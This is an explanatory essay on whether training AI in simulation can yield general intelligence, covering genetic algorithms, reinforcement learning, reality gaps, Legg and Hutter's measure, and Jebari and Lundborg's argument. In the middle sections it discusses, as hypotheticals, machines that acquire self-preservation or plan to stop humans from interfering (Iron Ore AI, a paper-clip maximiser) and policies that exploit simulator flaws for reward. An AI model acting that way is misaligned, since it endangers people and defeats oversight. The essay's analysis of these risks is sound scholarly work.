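# Can general intelligence be trained in simulation? The problem of specifying realistic environments and goals

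## How an agent is trained in a simulation

An AI program trained in simulation practises inside a computer model of a world before, or instead of, acting in the world itself. Roboticists use the method for machines that walk, fly and grasp, and driverless-car companies use it to practise driving in traffic. In *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, Hahm (2022) describes two steps, in which a designer builds a virtual world and then gives one or more AI agents a body in it. Hahm notes that the designer also has to supply the world's basic components by hand, because a simulation has no interacting molecules unless somebody programs them.

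Training in simulation works for many specific skills. People disagree about whether it could ever produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones. One view is that training selects an agent for success at the goals and in the environments its designers specified, so the agent will lack what it needs anywhere else. The opposing view is that if the goals and environments are broad enough, no collection of narrow tricks will be sufficient, and a general ability has to emerge. The example of a toy robot introduces most of the terms needed to follow this dispute.

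### A robot that collects cans

In her lectures on Complexity Explorer, an online course site, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses a virtual robot named Robby. Robby moves around a ten-by-ten grid in which each square is either empty or holds a soda can. It can detect only the contents of its own square and the four squares next to it. At each step it takes one of seven actions: move north, south, east or west, move in a random direction, stay put, or try to pick up a can. Robby gains 10 points for picking up a can, loses 1 point for trying to pick one up in an empty square, and loses 5 for crashing into a wall.

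Robby is the *agent*, the system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a table. Each of the five visible squares can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, and the table lists one action for each. Some combinations, such as a wall in all five places, can never occur, but the table in Mitchell's lecture on Complexity Explorer includes them. Most current systems use a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values instead of a table.

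The *environment* is everything the agent acts on during training, including how it changes and what the agent can observe. Robby's environment includes the grid, the walls, the cans and the limit of five visible squares. The *goal specification* is the scoring rule that defines success, here the scores of 10, −1 and −5. Mitchell specified both before training began, but she did not specify how Robby should collect the cans.

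### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Each of the 243 entries has seven choices, so there are 7²⁴³ possible policies, a number with 206 digits. No computer could try them all. A *genetic algorithm* searches this space by scoring many candidates, keeping the best, and making new candidates from them. Mitchell's version, as she explains on Complexity Explorer, starts with 200 randomly filled tables. One generation then runs as follows.

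1. Score. The program lets each policy control Robby for a set number of actions on many different random layouts of cans. The policy's average number of points is its *fitness*.
2. Select. The program draws two parents from the 200 by a lottery in which fitter policies have better odds.
3. Recombine. It picks a random point in the list of 243 entries and makes a child from the first parent's entries up to that point and the second parent's entries after it.
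4. Mutate. It overwrites a few of the child's entries with random actions. Fletcher (2010), in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*, a set of course slides on the same exercise, suggests a chance of 0.005 for each entry, or a little over one overwritten entry per child.

The program repeats selection, recombination and mutation until it has a full new generation. It then discards the old one and goes back to scoring.

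In the first generation, even the best policy scored below zero. In one run that Mitchell shows on Complexity Explorer, the best policy reached about 240 points by generation 200 and 492 by generation 1,000. The maximum is about 500, since a layout holds about fifty cans on average. Mitchell had also written a policy by hand, which picks up a can if there is one at the current position, otherwise steps towards a neighbouring can, and otherwise moves at random. It averaged 346 points, while the best evolved policy in her comparison averaged 486. Mitchell says on Complexity Explorer that it was not trivial to work out why the evolved policy was better, because the algorithm produces a string of 243 numbers without explaining how they work together.

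A search of this kind can therefore outperform its designer at the task the designer set. But the only improvements it selected for were higher scores on those grids. A change that would help a robot on a staircase adds no points there, so selection cannot favour it.

### Reinforcement learning, and why anyone simulates

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. It differs from a genetic algorithm mainly in when the feedback arrives. Suppose Robby walks into a wall on its third move. A genetic algorithm counts that mistake only at the end, as part of a total score for everything Robby did. Reinforcement learning can immediately make that move less likely in that situation. Poole and Mackworth's textbook (section *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*, artint.info) calls the way evolutionary algorithms use experience very wasteful for this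 reason, but adds that they sometimes find creative solutions that other methods miss. Evolutionary algorithms also work on large networks. In 2017, Such, Stanley, Clune and colleagues evolved neural networks with over four million parameters that performed well on Atari video games and on making a simulated humanoid walk (*Deep Neuroevolution*).

Both methods keep whatever raises the specified score in the specified environment, and in their basic forms nothing else determines what they keep. For the question of general intelligence, this similarity matters more than the difference between them.

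Both also need an enormous amount of practice, which is the main reason to use simulation. If each of Robby's policies is scored on 100 layouts, a thousand generations of 200 policies take 20 million sessions. At one minute each, a single physical robot would need about 38 years. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports that current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time and at a fraction of the cost of real hardware. A simulated robot can also fall over without damaging equipment or injuring anyone. An experimenter can repeat a simulated trial exactly, which the survey calls impossible with physical robots. The survey also cites drone-racing policies, learned with the help of simulation, that beat human champions.

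### What training maximises

Robby has one goal and many can layouts. More ambitious projects vary the goal too, so it helps to think of training as covering n pairs, each made of an environment e and a goal specification g. If S(π, e, g) is the score that policy π earns in environment e under goal g, then training looks for the policy with the highest average:

J(π) = (1/n) × [S(π, e₁, g₁) + S(π, e₂, g₂) + … + S(π, eₙ, gₙ)]

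This is the *training objective*. Nothing outside the n pairs enters into it.

Designers write a *task generator*, a program that produces thousands of environments and goals by varying a fixed set of ingredients, rather than writing each pair by hand. For each of 100 squares, Robby's generator either places a can or doesn't, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰. None of them contains a bottle, a slope or a second robot. The number of environments a generator can produce is therefore a poor measure of how much they differ.

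### Two ways to fall short

An agent can score well in training and badly in the real world for two different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

Suppose an engineer gives Robby a large neural network in place of the table, lets it observe the whole grid, and trains it repeatedly on the same 20 layouts. The network averages 480 points on those layouts but only 390 on 1,000 new ones from the generator, because it has in effect memorised 20 good routes. This is *overfitting*, which means scoring well on the training cases by means that fail on other cases. The 90-point drop is the *generalisation gap*, the difference in average score between the training cases and new cases from the same task generator.

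*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap in the same way, as the average score on the training tasks minus the average on the test tasks. When both sets of tasks come from the same source, the gap shows how far the agent has overfitted, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses it for this purpose. The gap can mislead on its own, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at the test score.

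To continue the invented example, the engineer now builds a physical Robby and sets it loose in an office with real cans. Some are dented, some roll away when the gripper touches them, and the wheels slip on the carpet. The average falls from 390 to 210. Those 180 points are the *reality gap*, the further loss when the agent moves from the simulation to the real world, where it meets things that the generator never produces. The whole shortfall is the sum of the two:

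training score − real score = (training score − score on new simulated cases) + (score on new simulated cases − real score)

270 = 90 + 180

Training on more layouts from the generator should reduce the 90, because a network can't memorise a route for each of a million layouts. But it may not reduce the 180 at all, because going from 20 layouts to a million adds no carpet.

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues defines the terms a little differently, using "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in score. The mismatch has many sources. Most simulators treat robot parts as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate, and reduce friction and contact to simple formulas. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor can deliver less force than the policy relies on.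 They replace people with simplified figures that move in preset patterns. A policy can also earn a high score by exploiting such errors, because training reinforces any behavior that earns points, even if the points come from a flaw in the simulator.

Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the real world is both out of reach and unnecessary, because a policy can still transfer if it is robust to the differences. Domain randomisation, one way to make a policy robust, varies the simulator's physical and visual settings during training. Transfer still depends on what the training tasks have in common with the new ones. Kirk and colleagues treat the move from simulation to reality as one instance of testing an agent on tasks from a different source than its training tasks. They point out that one can easily construct collections of tasks in which an agent can't succeed on the new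 ones without strong prior knowledge of them. They don't prove this, but it is hard to deny: if a red button opens the door in every training task and sets off an explosion in every new one, no amount of training will help.

### A measure of general intelligence

None of this yet says what it would take for an agent to count as generally intelligent. The most widely known formal answer comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (The sentence has "goals", not "its goals", a difference that becomes important when Jebari and Lundborg quote it.) Their formula is:

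Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment. It includes the rule that hands out reward, so the goal is already part of it and needs no separate symbol.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
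- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million.

The sum runs over many environments because a high score in one may reflect only specialisation. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its V is very high for chess and low everywhere else, so its Υ is very low. They rank it below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program gains at least a little in almost every environment. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified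 it.

The environments are weighted because E is infinite, and nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many things. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Its objection applies to the weights and not to the requirement that an agent do well across many environments, which is the part that matters for training in simulation.

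Nobody can compute Υ, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tried to approximate Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and any real test can only try an agent on a finite sample of environments. The training objective J, like Υ, adds up an agent's scores across environments, but it covers only the n pairs that a designer's generator happened to produce, while Υ covers every computable environment. An agent with a high J has a high Υ only if whatever earned it the high J also works in the other environments.

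A high Υ would not guarantee competence in an office or on a road either. Environments that detailed presumably take long programs to describe, so they have little weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. An agent scores well mainly by learning. It starts without knowing which environment it is in, and V adds up its rewards from the first step, so any rewards it misses while finding out lower its total. An agent could therefore be generally intelligent in their sense and still know nothing about carpets when it arrived in the real world, provided it learned about them quickly.

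## The argument: a simulation teaches only what its designer specified

Training in simulation starts from goals that a designer chose. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that a machine with one narrow goal could not acquire broader ones by improving itself. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), AlphaZero started with only the basic rules and went on to beat world-champion programs at all three games. It learned by repeated trial and error, but it had to train separately on each game because mastering Go did not enable it to play chess.

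### Beliefs, desires and AlphaZero

Jebari and Lundborg rely on the belief/desire model, a standard philosophical account in which an agent acts because it has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach, but it doesn't determine which destination the traveller has.

On Jebari and Lundborg's definition, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness. They attribute beliefs and desires to a machine whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so even a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a set value. It has no desire about the room's temperature, since it will switch on the air conditioning in a cool room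 if sunlight heats the thermometer.

They count a dog, unlike a thermostat, as a general agent because the dog's desires are *productive*. They define a desire's productivity as "the extent to which it can direct behavior in a diverse set of situations". A productive desire usually works by combining with beliefs to produce new, more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby comes to want that salad.

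Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero as wanting to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. This desire can lead only to other desires about the chessboard, such as wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3. A desire to win chess matches, they argue, would be much more productive, because a machine that had it and knew enough about the world would try to persuade people to play against it. A desire to make as many paper clips as possible sounds narrow but is more productive still. If a machine with that desire came to believe that humans would try to stop it, it would also want to remove the threat.

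### Why a specialised agent stays specialised

The next step depends on a difference between how agents acquire beliefs and how they acquire desires. If I believe that it is raining, I can look out of the window and correct my belief if it is wrong. But I can't learn whether to want rain by looking. I will come to want it only if I already want something connected with it, such as a good harvest. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that the world can reinforce an agent's beliefs, but only the agent's existing desires can reinforce its desires.

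They argue that an agent therefore can't derive a desire more productive than the ones it already has. The desire to reach a winning position can produce the desire to play d2 to d3, but not the other way round. So AlphaZero could become arbitrarily good at chess without wanting to make a paper clip. A machine that wanted paper clips, however, would take up chess if it thought winning would help it make them.

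Jebari and Lundborg conclude that human beings could in principle create general agency in AI, but that it "cannot be spontaneously produced by a non-general AI agent" through an endogenous process, meaning one that comes from within the machine, such as self-improvement. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *why AlphaZero cannot become a general agent*, might suggest. Their 2019 preprint has the same conclusion, but doesn't specify that the creators would be human. They are arguing against a scenario they find in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which agent-like behaviour emerges by accident from a powerful search process.

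None of this rules out training a general agent in a simulation. Jebari and Lundborg consider the objection that natural selection turned simple organisms into general agents. They reply that selection counts as an external influence, a kind of programmer. A genetic algorithm also applies selection to its candidates, so by their account it could give a machine more productive desires. They add only that evolutionary computation is notoriously slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it, and that general agents are much more likely to come from deliberate design.

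### Iron Ore AI and other hard cases

Jebari and Lundborg test their view on an imaginary machine called Iron Ore AI. It desires to produce pig iron from iron ore but has few beliefs and little intelligence, so its makers mistake it for a specialised system. It then improves its own intelligence. It learns that a lot of ore lies under human settlements and that removing the settlements is the most effective way to extract it, and it starts planning how to stop people from interfering.

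This looks like a specialised machine becoming general. Jebari and Lundborg reply that Iron Ore AI was a general agent from the start and lacked only intelligence, much like a dog. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, though they leave a thorough defence of that claim for elsewhere. Their reply preserves their conclusion, but the makers in the story had no way to tell which kind of machine they had built. If a productive desire can go unnoticed until the machine becomes intelligent, knowing that specialised agents stay specialised does little to help anyone decide whether a given system is safe.

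Jebari and Lundborg also respond to an objection from Linda Linsefors about a robotic lawn mower. Unlike AlphaZero, whose desires concern a model of a chessboard, a mower works in the real world. It might learn that sticks jam its blades and infer a desire to remove the tree that drops them. Jebari and Lundborg answer that people read too much into such machines. A robot vacuum cleaner appears to want a clean room, but it has something closer to a rule for turning through a random angle whenever it hits an obstacle.

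The physicist Max Tegmark describes a computer that controls a character in a maze and earns points when the character saves sheep. Because the character can't save sheep if a wolf kills it, Tegmark says the computer acquires a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg say the computer has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves earns the most points, and that it would not avoid other predators in the maze.

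Whether they are right about what the computer desires depends on how varied its training was, and an experiment can answer that question. If the computer practised in one maze with one wolf, a memorised sequence is enough and they are probably right. If it practised in thousands of mazes with many different predators, no single sequence would score well, and a policy that kept its distance from anything dangerous would beat one that didn't.

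### Where the argument about desires goes wrong

Critics have pointed out that the published version of the paper misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, writing "its goals" where the original has "goals". A rock whose goal was to do nothing would achieve that goal in almost every environment, so it would count as highly intelligent under the misquoted definition. Under the original definition, it would have to succeed at many different goals, because each environment in Legg and Hutter's sum has its own reward.

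The mistake affects Jebari and Lundborg's claim that a machine can be superintelligent without being general. They use "intelligence" to mean how well an agent satisfies its own desires, so they count AlphaZero as superintelligent at chess and cats as general agents that are not superintelligent. They can define the word this way, but Legg and Hutter's measure, which would score AlphaZero close to Deep Blue, doesn't support that definition. The mistake doesn't affect the argument that narrow desires can't produce broad ones, because that argument doesn't depend on the definition.

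A more damaging objection is that if an agent can get new desires only from old ones, it is hard to see how it got its first. Jebari and Lundborg allow for an outside influence on the first desire, but critics reply that the same influence can keep operating throughout training. An agent can acquire a desire either by reasoning from an old one, as the rabbit does with the salad, or because something alters the agent itself. Training works in the second way. A neural network with random parameters has no desire to win at the computer game StarCraft, but after training it behaves as though it had one, because the training algorithm changed its parameters.

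The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates this arrangement with a program that plays the arcade game PacMan. An inner algorithm reads the pixels on the screen and chooses moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it tends to play better. The inner algorithm can't get from playing PacMan to making paper clips by thinking, but the outer algorithm could turn it into a paper-clip maker if the score rewarded paper clips.

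This makes the word "endogenous" hard to apply. Changes made by training come from outside if the agent is only the inner player, but from within if the agent also includes the training algorithm. Both descriptions fit the same computation, yet the first is compatible with Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion and the second seems to refute it. They could answer that the combined system was already general, since the training algorithm can adjust a player to many different circumstances. But that algorithm is a simple procedure for changing numbers. Calling it a general agent would also undercut their case against Bostrom, because the search processes he had in mind would be general agents too.

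The critics conclude that an agent without general agency might develop it during training if the environment is complex enough. In that case, a different argument applies, which depends on what the designer puts into the environment and the goals.

### The argument about simulations

Someone who doubts that simulation can produce general intelligence doesn't need a theory of desire. The argument can be set out as follows.

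1. Training in simulation keeps whatever raises the score under the goals and in the environments that the designer specified.
2. If an ability makes no difference to that score, training has no tendency to produce or preserve it, except as a by-product of something that does.
3. Any specification that people can write leaves out much of the real world, and many of the goals that an agent might have to pursue there.
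4. The agent will therefore leave training without some of the abilities and information that those goals require.
5. An agent that lacks them can't achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones.
6. So training in simulation alone can't produce general intelligence.

Premise 1 roughly describes how training works, and few people would dispute premise 3. Premise 2 has some support from reinforcement learning. *orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on how AI systems represent their goals, notes that a policy that is optimal under one reward may do very poorly under another. This applies especially to systems that learn their actions directly from reward, without building a separate model of the world that they could reuse for a different purpose.

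The argument is weakest at the exception for by-products in premise 2 and at the step from 4 to 5. An ability that training selected for one reason may be useful for many others, and an agent that leaves the simulation without some piece of information may be able to learn it afterwards.

### A program that mows lawns

Programmers have used genetic algorithms to evolve lawn-mowing programs. *Lawn Images*, a page from Grammidity, a project for evolving computer programs, shows many candidate mowers at work. The software typically finds a program that mows at least 99% of the lawn, and does so fairly quickly even with a small population. The mower described below is a simpler, invented example.

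Imagine a lawn of 8 by 8 squares. The mower starts in the north-west corner, moves one square at a time, and scores a point for each square it mows. A genetic algorithm finds a program that is just a list of 63 moves: seven squares east, one south, seven west, one south, and so on until the mower has covered all 64 squares, which gives the highest possible score.

On a lawn of 10 by 10 squares, the same program makes its 63 moves and stops. It has mown 64 of the 100 squares and left an unmown strip two squares wide along the eastern and southern sides. On an 8 by 8 lawn with a pond of four squares in the middle, the mower completes three rows, mows three squares of the fourth and drives into the water. It has mown 27 of the 60 squares of grass.

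Another program might use a sensor to detect edges and water, keep a record of where it has been, and head for the nearest unmown grass until none is left. The two programs compare like this:

| Lawn | Fixed list of 63 moves | Program that uses a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 by 10 | 64% | 100% |
| 8 by 8 with a pond | 45% | 100% |
| Average | 70% | 100% |

If the genetic algorithm scores its candidates only on the first lawn, the two programs tie. The second is far more useful, but selection can't favour it, so the algorithm will keep whichever it finds first. If the algorithm uses all three lawns, the second program scores 30 points higher.

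The designer now writes a task generator for rectangular lawns with sides of 5 to 20 squares and up to three ponds each. This allows 256 combinations of length and width, before counting ponds. A fixed list of moves will do badly on most of them, so selection favours programs that use the sensor. The winner can mow a 13 by 17 lawn that wasn't in its training. If it has enough memory, it can probably also mow a 30 by 30 lawn, which is larger than any the generator can produce. Nobody specified that ability, which is a by-product of selection on smaller lawns.

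A real garden also contains a hose, a steep bank where the wheels slip, a sleeping hedgehog, and a patch of seedlings that the owner wants to keep. The mower's sensor can report only unmown grass, mown grass, an edge or water. If the hedgehog registers as unmown grass, the mower will run over it. Even a mower that could recognise the seedlings would not have learned to spare them, because its score counted only squares.

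The argument is right that a billion more lawns from the same generator would not help, just as more can layouts would not help Robby. The designer could add hedgehogs only if she knew that gardens have them, and she would still have to think of whatever else the generator leaves out.

### A limit on what the policy can know

The mower's failure to learn about hedgehogs is an example of a general limit. We can state this limit exactly using information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If k possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is true is log₂ k bits, so four possibilities give 2 bits. The *mutual information* between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

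Let W stand for the facts about the real world, Z for the simulator and goals together, and Π for the policy that comes out of training. Suppose that the world can affect the policy only through Z. Anyone who knew Z completely would then learn nothing more about the world by examining the policy. The *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, gives:

I(W; Π) ≤ I(W; Z)

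In words, the policy can't contain more information about the world than the simulator and goals do.

The proof is short. The information that Z and Π together carry about W can be added up in either order, starting with Z or starting with Π:

I(W; Z) + I(W; Π | Z) = I(W; Π) + I(W; Z | Π)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(W; Π | Z) is the information the policy adds about the world for someone who already knows the simulator and goals. By assumption, this is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(W; Π) can't be larger than I(W; Z).

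Suppose a customer's pond is equally likely to be in any of the four corners of her garden. The uncertainty about its position is 2 bits. The designer knows only that it is on the northern side, so he puts ponds in the two northern corners of his training lawns, in equal numbers. His simulator contains 1 bit of information about the pond. However many generations the policy trains for, it can't do better than an even guess between north-east and north-west. The genetic algorithm's random mutations don't help, because they don't depend on where the customer's pond is.

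The result holds only if Z includes everything through which the world influenced the training. If the designer tries the mower in the garden, watches it roll into the pond and corrects his simulator, information from the real garden has entered the training. The same is true if he compares ten finished policies in the garden and keeps the best. Training described as "simulation only" may therefore have used a good deal of real-world information.

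One reader discussing the journalist Timothy B. Lee's article *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, at Understanding AI, reached a similar view without the mathematics. The reader doubted that an AI with imperfect information could teach another AI to have better knowledge, but thought it could still let the other practise acting in different scenarios. The reader compared this to a role-playing game, where the game master's picture of the world limits what the players can find out about it. The inequality limits only the knowledge an AI can gain from a simulation, not its practice at acting.

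### What the limit leaves open

In chess, practice can achieve a great deal without any new information. The game has no hidden information or chance, so the rules already determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. A complete guide to perfect play would add nothing to the rules for someone with unlimited time to calculate. But nobody has unlimited time, and a beginner who has just read the rules plays terribly. AlphaZero started with the rules and became better than any human player. This didn't violate the data processing inequality, under which anything that can be worked out from the rules counts as information already in them.

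The same can happen whenever a designer puts correct rules into a simulator without knowing what follows from them. If an engineer programs the laws of motion accurately, the agent may learn a way of walking or steering that no engineer had thought of, and it may work on a real machine. So a simulation teaches only what its designer specified in the sense that the agent can learn only what follows from the rules, layouts and scores the designer wrote, but AlphaZero shows that this can include things the designer didn't know.

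Chess is an unusually favourable case, however. Lee argues in Understanding AI that a computer that wins at chess on a digital board has won the real game, whereas a program that drives a simulated car well has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one. AlphaZero's training environment included every rule that would matter later, but no designer can specify everything that will matter in a garden.

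An agent may also leave its simulation knowing very little about the world but able to learn quickly. A third mower might train on lawns that each had one pond, equally likely to be in any of the four corners. It arrives at the customer's garden with no information about where her pond is, but it has learned to look before it mows. One observation tells it whether the pond is north or south, and a second tells it whether the pond is east or west. Together they give it the full 2 bits, none of which were in its simulator. This doesn't violate the inequality, which stopped applying once the mower's sensor gave it direct access to the garden.

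Premise 5 therefore doesn't follow automatically from premise 4. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require an agent to know its environment in advance, so an agent isn't disqualified for lacking facts it can learn. A defender of the argument must also show that simulation can't produce the ability to learn.

That stronger claim has some merit, because an agent's ways of learning also reflect the world in which it acquired them. If the simulator deducts one point for driving into a pond and then lets the mower carry on, trial and error is a good strategy, and a mower trained this way will drive into a real pond to find out what happens. It needed to know that some mistakes are permanent, a fact that takes very few bits to state but that only the designer could have put into the simulator. So some of what an agent must know before it can learn safely is like the position of the pond, in that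 the agent can learn it in simulation only if the designer includes it. How many such facts there are, and whether designers can think of them all, are empirical questions.

### A set of goals too broad for tricks

People who think simulation could produce a general learner usually accept that training keeps only what raises the score. They propose to use this by choosing goals and environments so varied that scoring well requires a general ability.

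An agent with limited memory cannot memorise the answers to a large enough set of tasks. Suppose a generator produces 2³⁰ tasks, a little over a billion, each of which requires choosing the right one of two doors, and no pattern connects the right doors across tasks. Memorising every answer would take 2³⁰ bits, or about 134 megabytes, so a policy with one megabyte of memory could store less than 1% of them. But if the agent gets two attempts at each task, a few lines of code can solve all of them by trying the left door first and then, if that fails, the right one. Training selects for learning within the task because it takes less memory than storing the answers.

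The hope is that this extends to richer tasks. Whether an agent is mowing a lawn, playing a game or repairing an engine, it helps to explore before committing to a plan, remember which actions worked and notice when a plan has failed. If very different kinds of training all reward these habits, an agent that learns them once and reuses them has an advantage over one that learns each task separately.

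The proposal also fits Jebari and Lundborg's terms. An agent trained on many goals must receive the current goal as an input, perhaps as a written instruction. If training succeeds, the agent has something like a desire to bring about whatever the instruction describes. That desire can direct behaviour in as many situations as the instructions cover, so it is productive by Jebari and Lundborg's definition. Their argument also allows a desire to be instilled from outside, as training does here.

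Some researchers think a single goal might be enough if the environment is sufficiently rich. Silver and colleagues suggested this in 2021 with the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to recognise dirt, handle crockery and perhaps persuade people to make less mess. *Reward is not enough* (2022) uses the same robot to dispute their conclusion, though it grants that they may have been deliberately provocative. In a simulated kitchen, at least, a designer who specifies only one reward still has to specify the environment. The robot will learn to persuade people only if the designer has simulated people it can persuade.

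A more basic limitation of breadth is that varied tasks rule out memorising but still allow any policy that fits what the tasks have in common. In the lawn mower example, a generator with hundreds of lawn sizes was enough to eliminate the fixed list of moves, but the winning program could still only mow lawns. To get general intelligence from a set of tasks, the designer needs tasks that can't be solved adequately without it, and nobody has a way to check in advance that a given set meets this condition.

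Training may also fail to find a general solution even when that solution would score highest. A search that has reached a patchwork of special-purpose methods averaging 95% may stay there if every small change lowers the average. The computation needed to run a general system also favours the patchwork. According to *orthogonality is expensive*, developers often prefer systems that learn a policy directly from reward because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later decision needs little. A more general system that searches for a good action every time needs more computation to run.

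A high score on the training tasks can't show which kind of agent has emerged, because training selected for that score. The evidence has to come from tasks of a different kind. DeepMind tried to provide such tasks with XLand, a simulated world with a very large set of goals.

### Who writes the set of goals?

The proposed solution, a broad set of goals, still requires designers to write tasks that cover everything an agent will need. The original worry was that they can't foresee all of this. A reader of Understanding AI jokingly suggested that the only way to get a good enough simulator of the world would be to have another generally intelligent AI build it first.

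Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give a more careful version of this worry. They argue that the main formal frameworks of machine learning leave out *Knightian uncertainty*, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can quantify. In their view, general intelligence includes robustness to a future that is unknown in kind as well as in detail, and reinforcement learning still often fails in situations that nobody foresaw, despite what they call staggering progress. A task generator is a clear example of the problem, because it assigns zero probability to anything outside its range.

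Still, a designer doesn't have to list every goal individually. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet they have produced problems that have occupied players for centuries. Hahm extends this idea, arguing that simulations based on suitable principles from nature could evolve increasingly intelligent species. The designer would define how the simulation starts, and many of the problems an agent faced would come from other agents. The designer would need rules with rich consequences, which is more realistic than foreseeing every problem. That might be enough to teach an agent how to learn, but it would not teach the agent anything about hedgehogs, because the rules of an invented world contain no information about animals that evolved in this one.

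Designers might also take goals from human writing or from animals. Human writing is full of goals, and a model that learns to imitate it may pick them up. Jebari and Lundborg point out that an AI that loses points for losing at chess needs a new scoring rule before it can learn Tetris, while pain leads an animal to avoid a huge variety of threats, including many that merely resemble the one that hurt it. Natural selection, not a programmer, produced pain, along with hunger, curiosity and eventually human intelligence, which is why Bostrom and others have considered whether a computer could repeat the process.

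## Human evolution: could it be repeated in a computer?

Human intelligence evolved without anyone setting it as a goal or designing the environment. Organisms that left more descendants became more common, and some of their descendants eventually became able to prove theorems. This ability can't have helped anyone to survive on the savannah, but it was a by-product of abilities that did. Premise 2 of the argument about simulations allows for this exception.

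Human evolution refutes the claim that selection for a narrow result can never produce a general ability. Its implications for simulation are less clear, because evolution took place in the real world, so there was no reality gap. Every fact that could affect an animal's survival was already present, whether or not anyone knew about it, while an engineer who wants to repeat the process in a computer has to build the simulated world first.

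### The evolutionary argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably produce it too before long, by which he means within centuries. People should be much faster because, unlike evolution, they have some foresight. Chalmers mentions several possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. He still thinks the argument makes a reasonable initial case.

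Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that are easy to run together. One treats evolution's success as a sign that intelligence isn't very hard to find, and infers that engineers will find it by some method or other. The other is about genetic algorithms in particular, and it has three premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. This was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that intelligence evolves on most planets with life.
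3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that our ancestors underwent.

If all three premises are true, genetic algorithms should soon produce systems with human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and devote their paper to the other two.

### Could Earth have been lucky?

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as people on Earth do. Because every evolved civilisation would observe this, however improbable its origin, our own existence may provide very little evidence about premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*.

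How little our own evolution tells us about the odds of intelligence evolving depends on an unsettled dispute about probability, which they illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The dispute is over how likely it then is that the coin landed heads.

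Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. If you are in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the factor of 100 in favour of heads and makes the two equally likely.

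The two approaches differ far more on evolution. If you reason as a random member of all evolved intelligent beings, the success of evolution on your planet isn't evidence for either easy or hard intelligence, because every such being observes it. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, the odds of easy over hard intelligence rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, since easy intelligence would produce that many times more planets with observers like you. That would settle premise 2 with almost no evidence. The assumption would also make you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, if you had given that idea any probability at all. This seems a good reason not to rely on the assumption.

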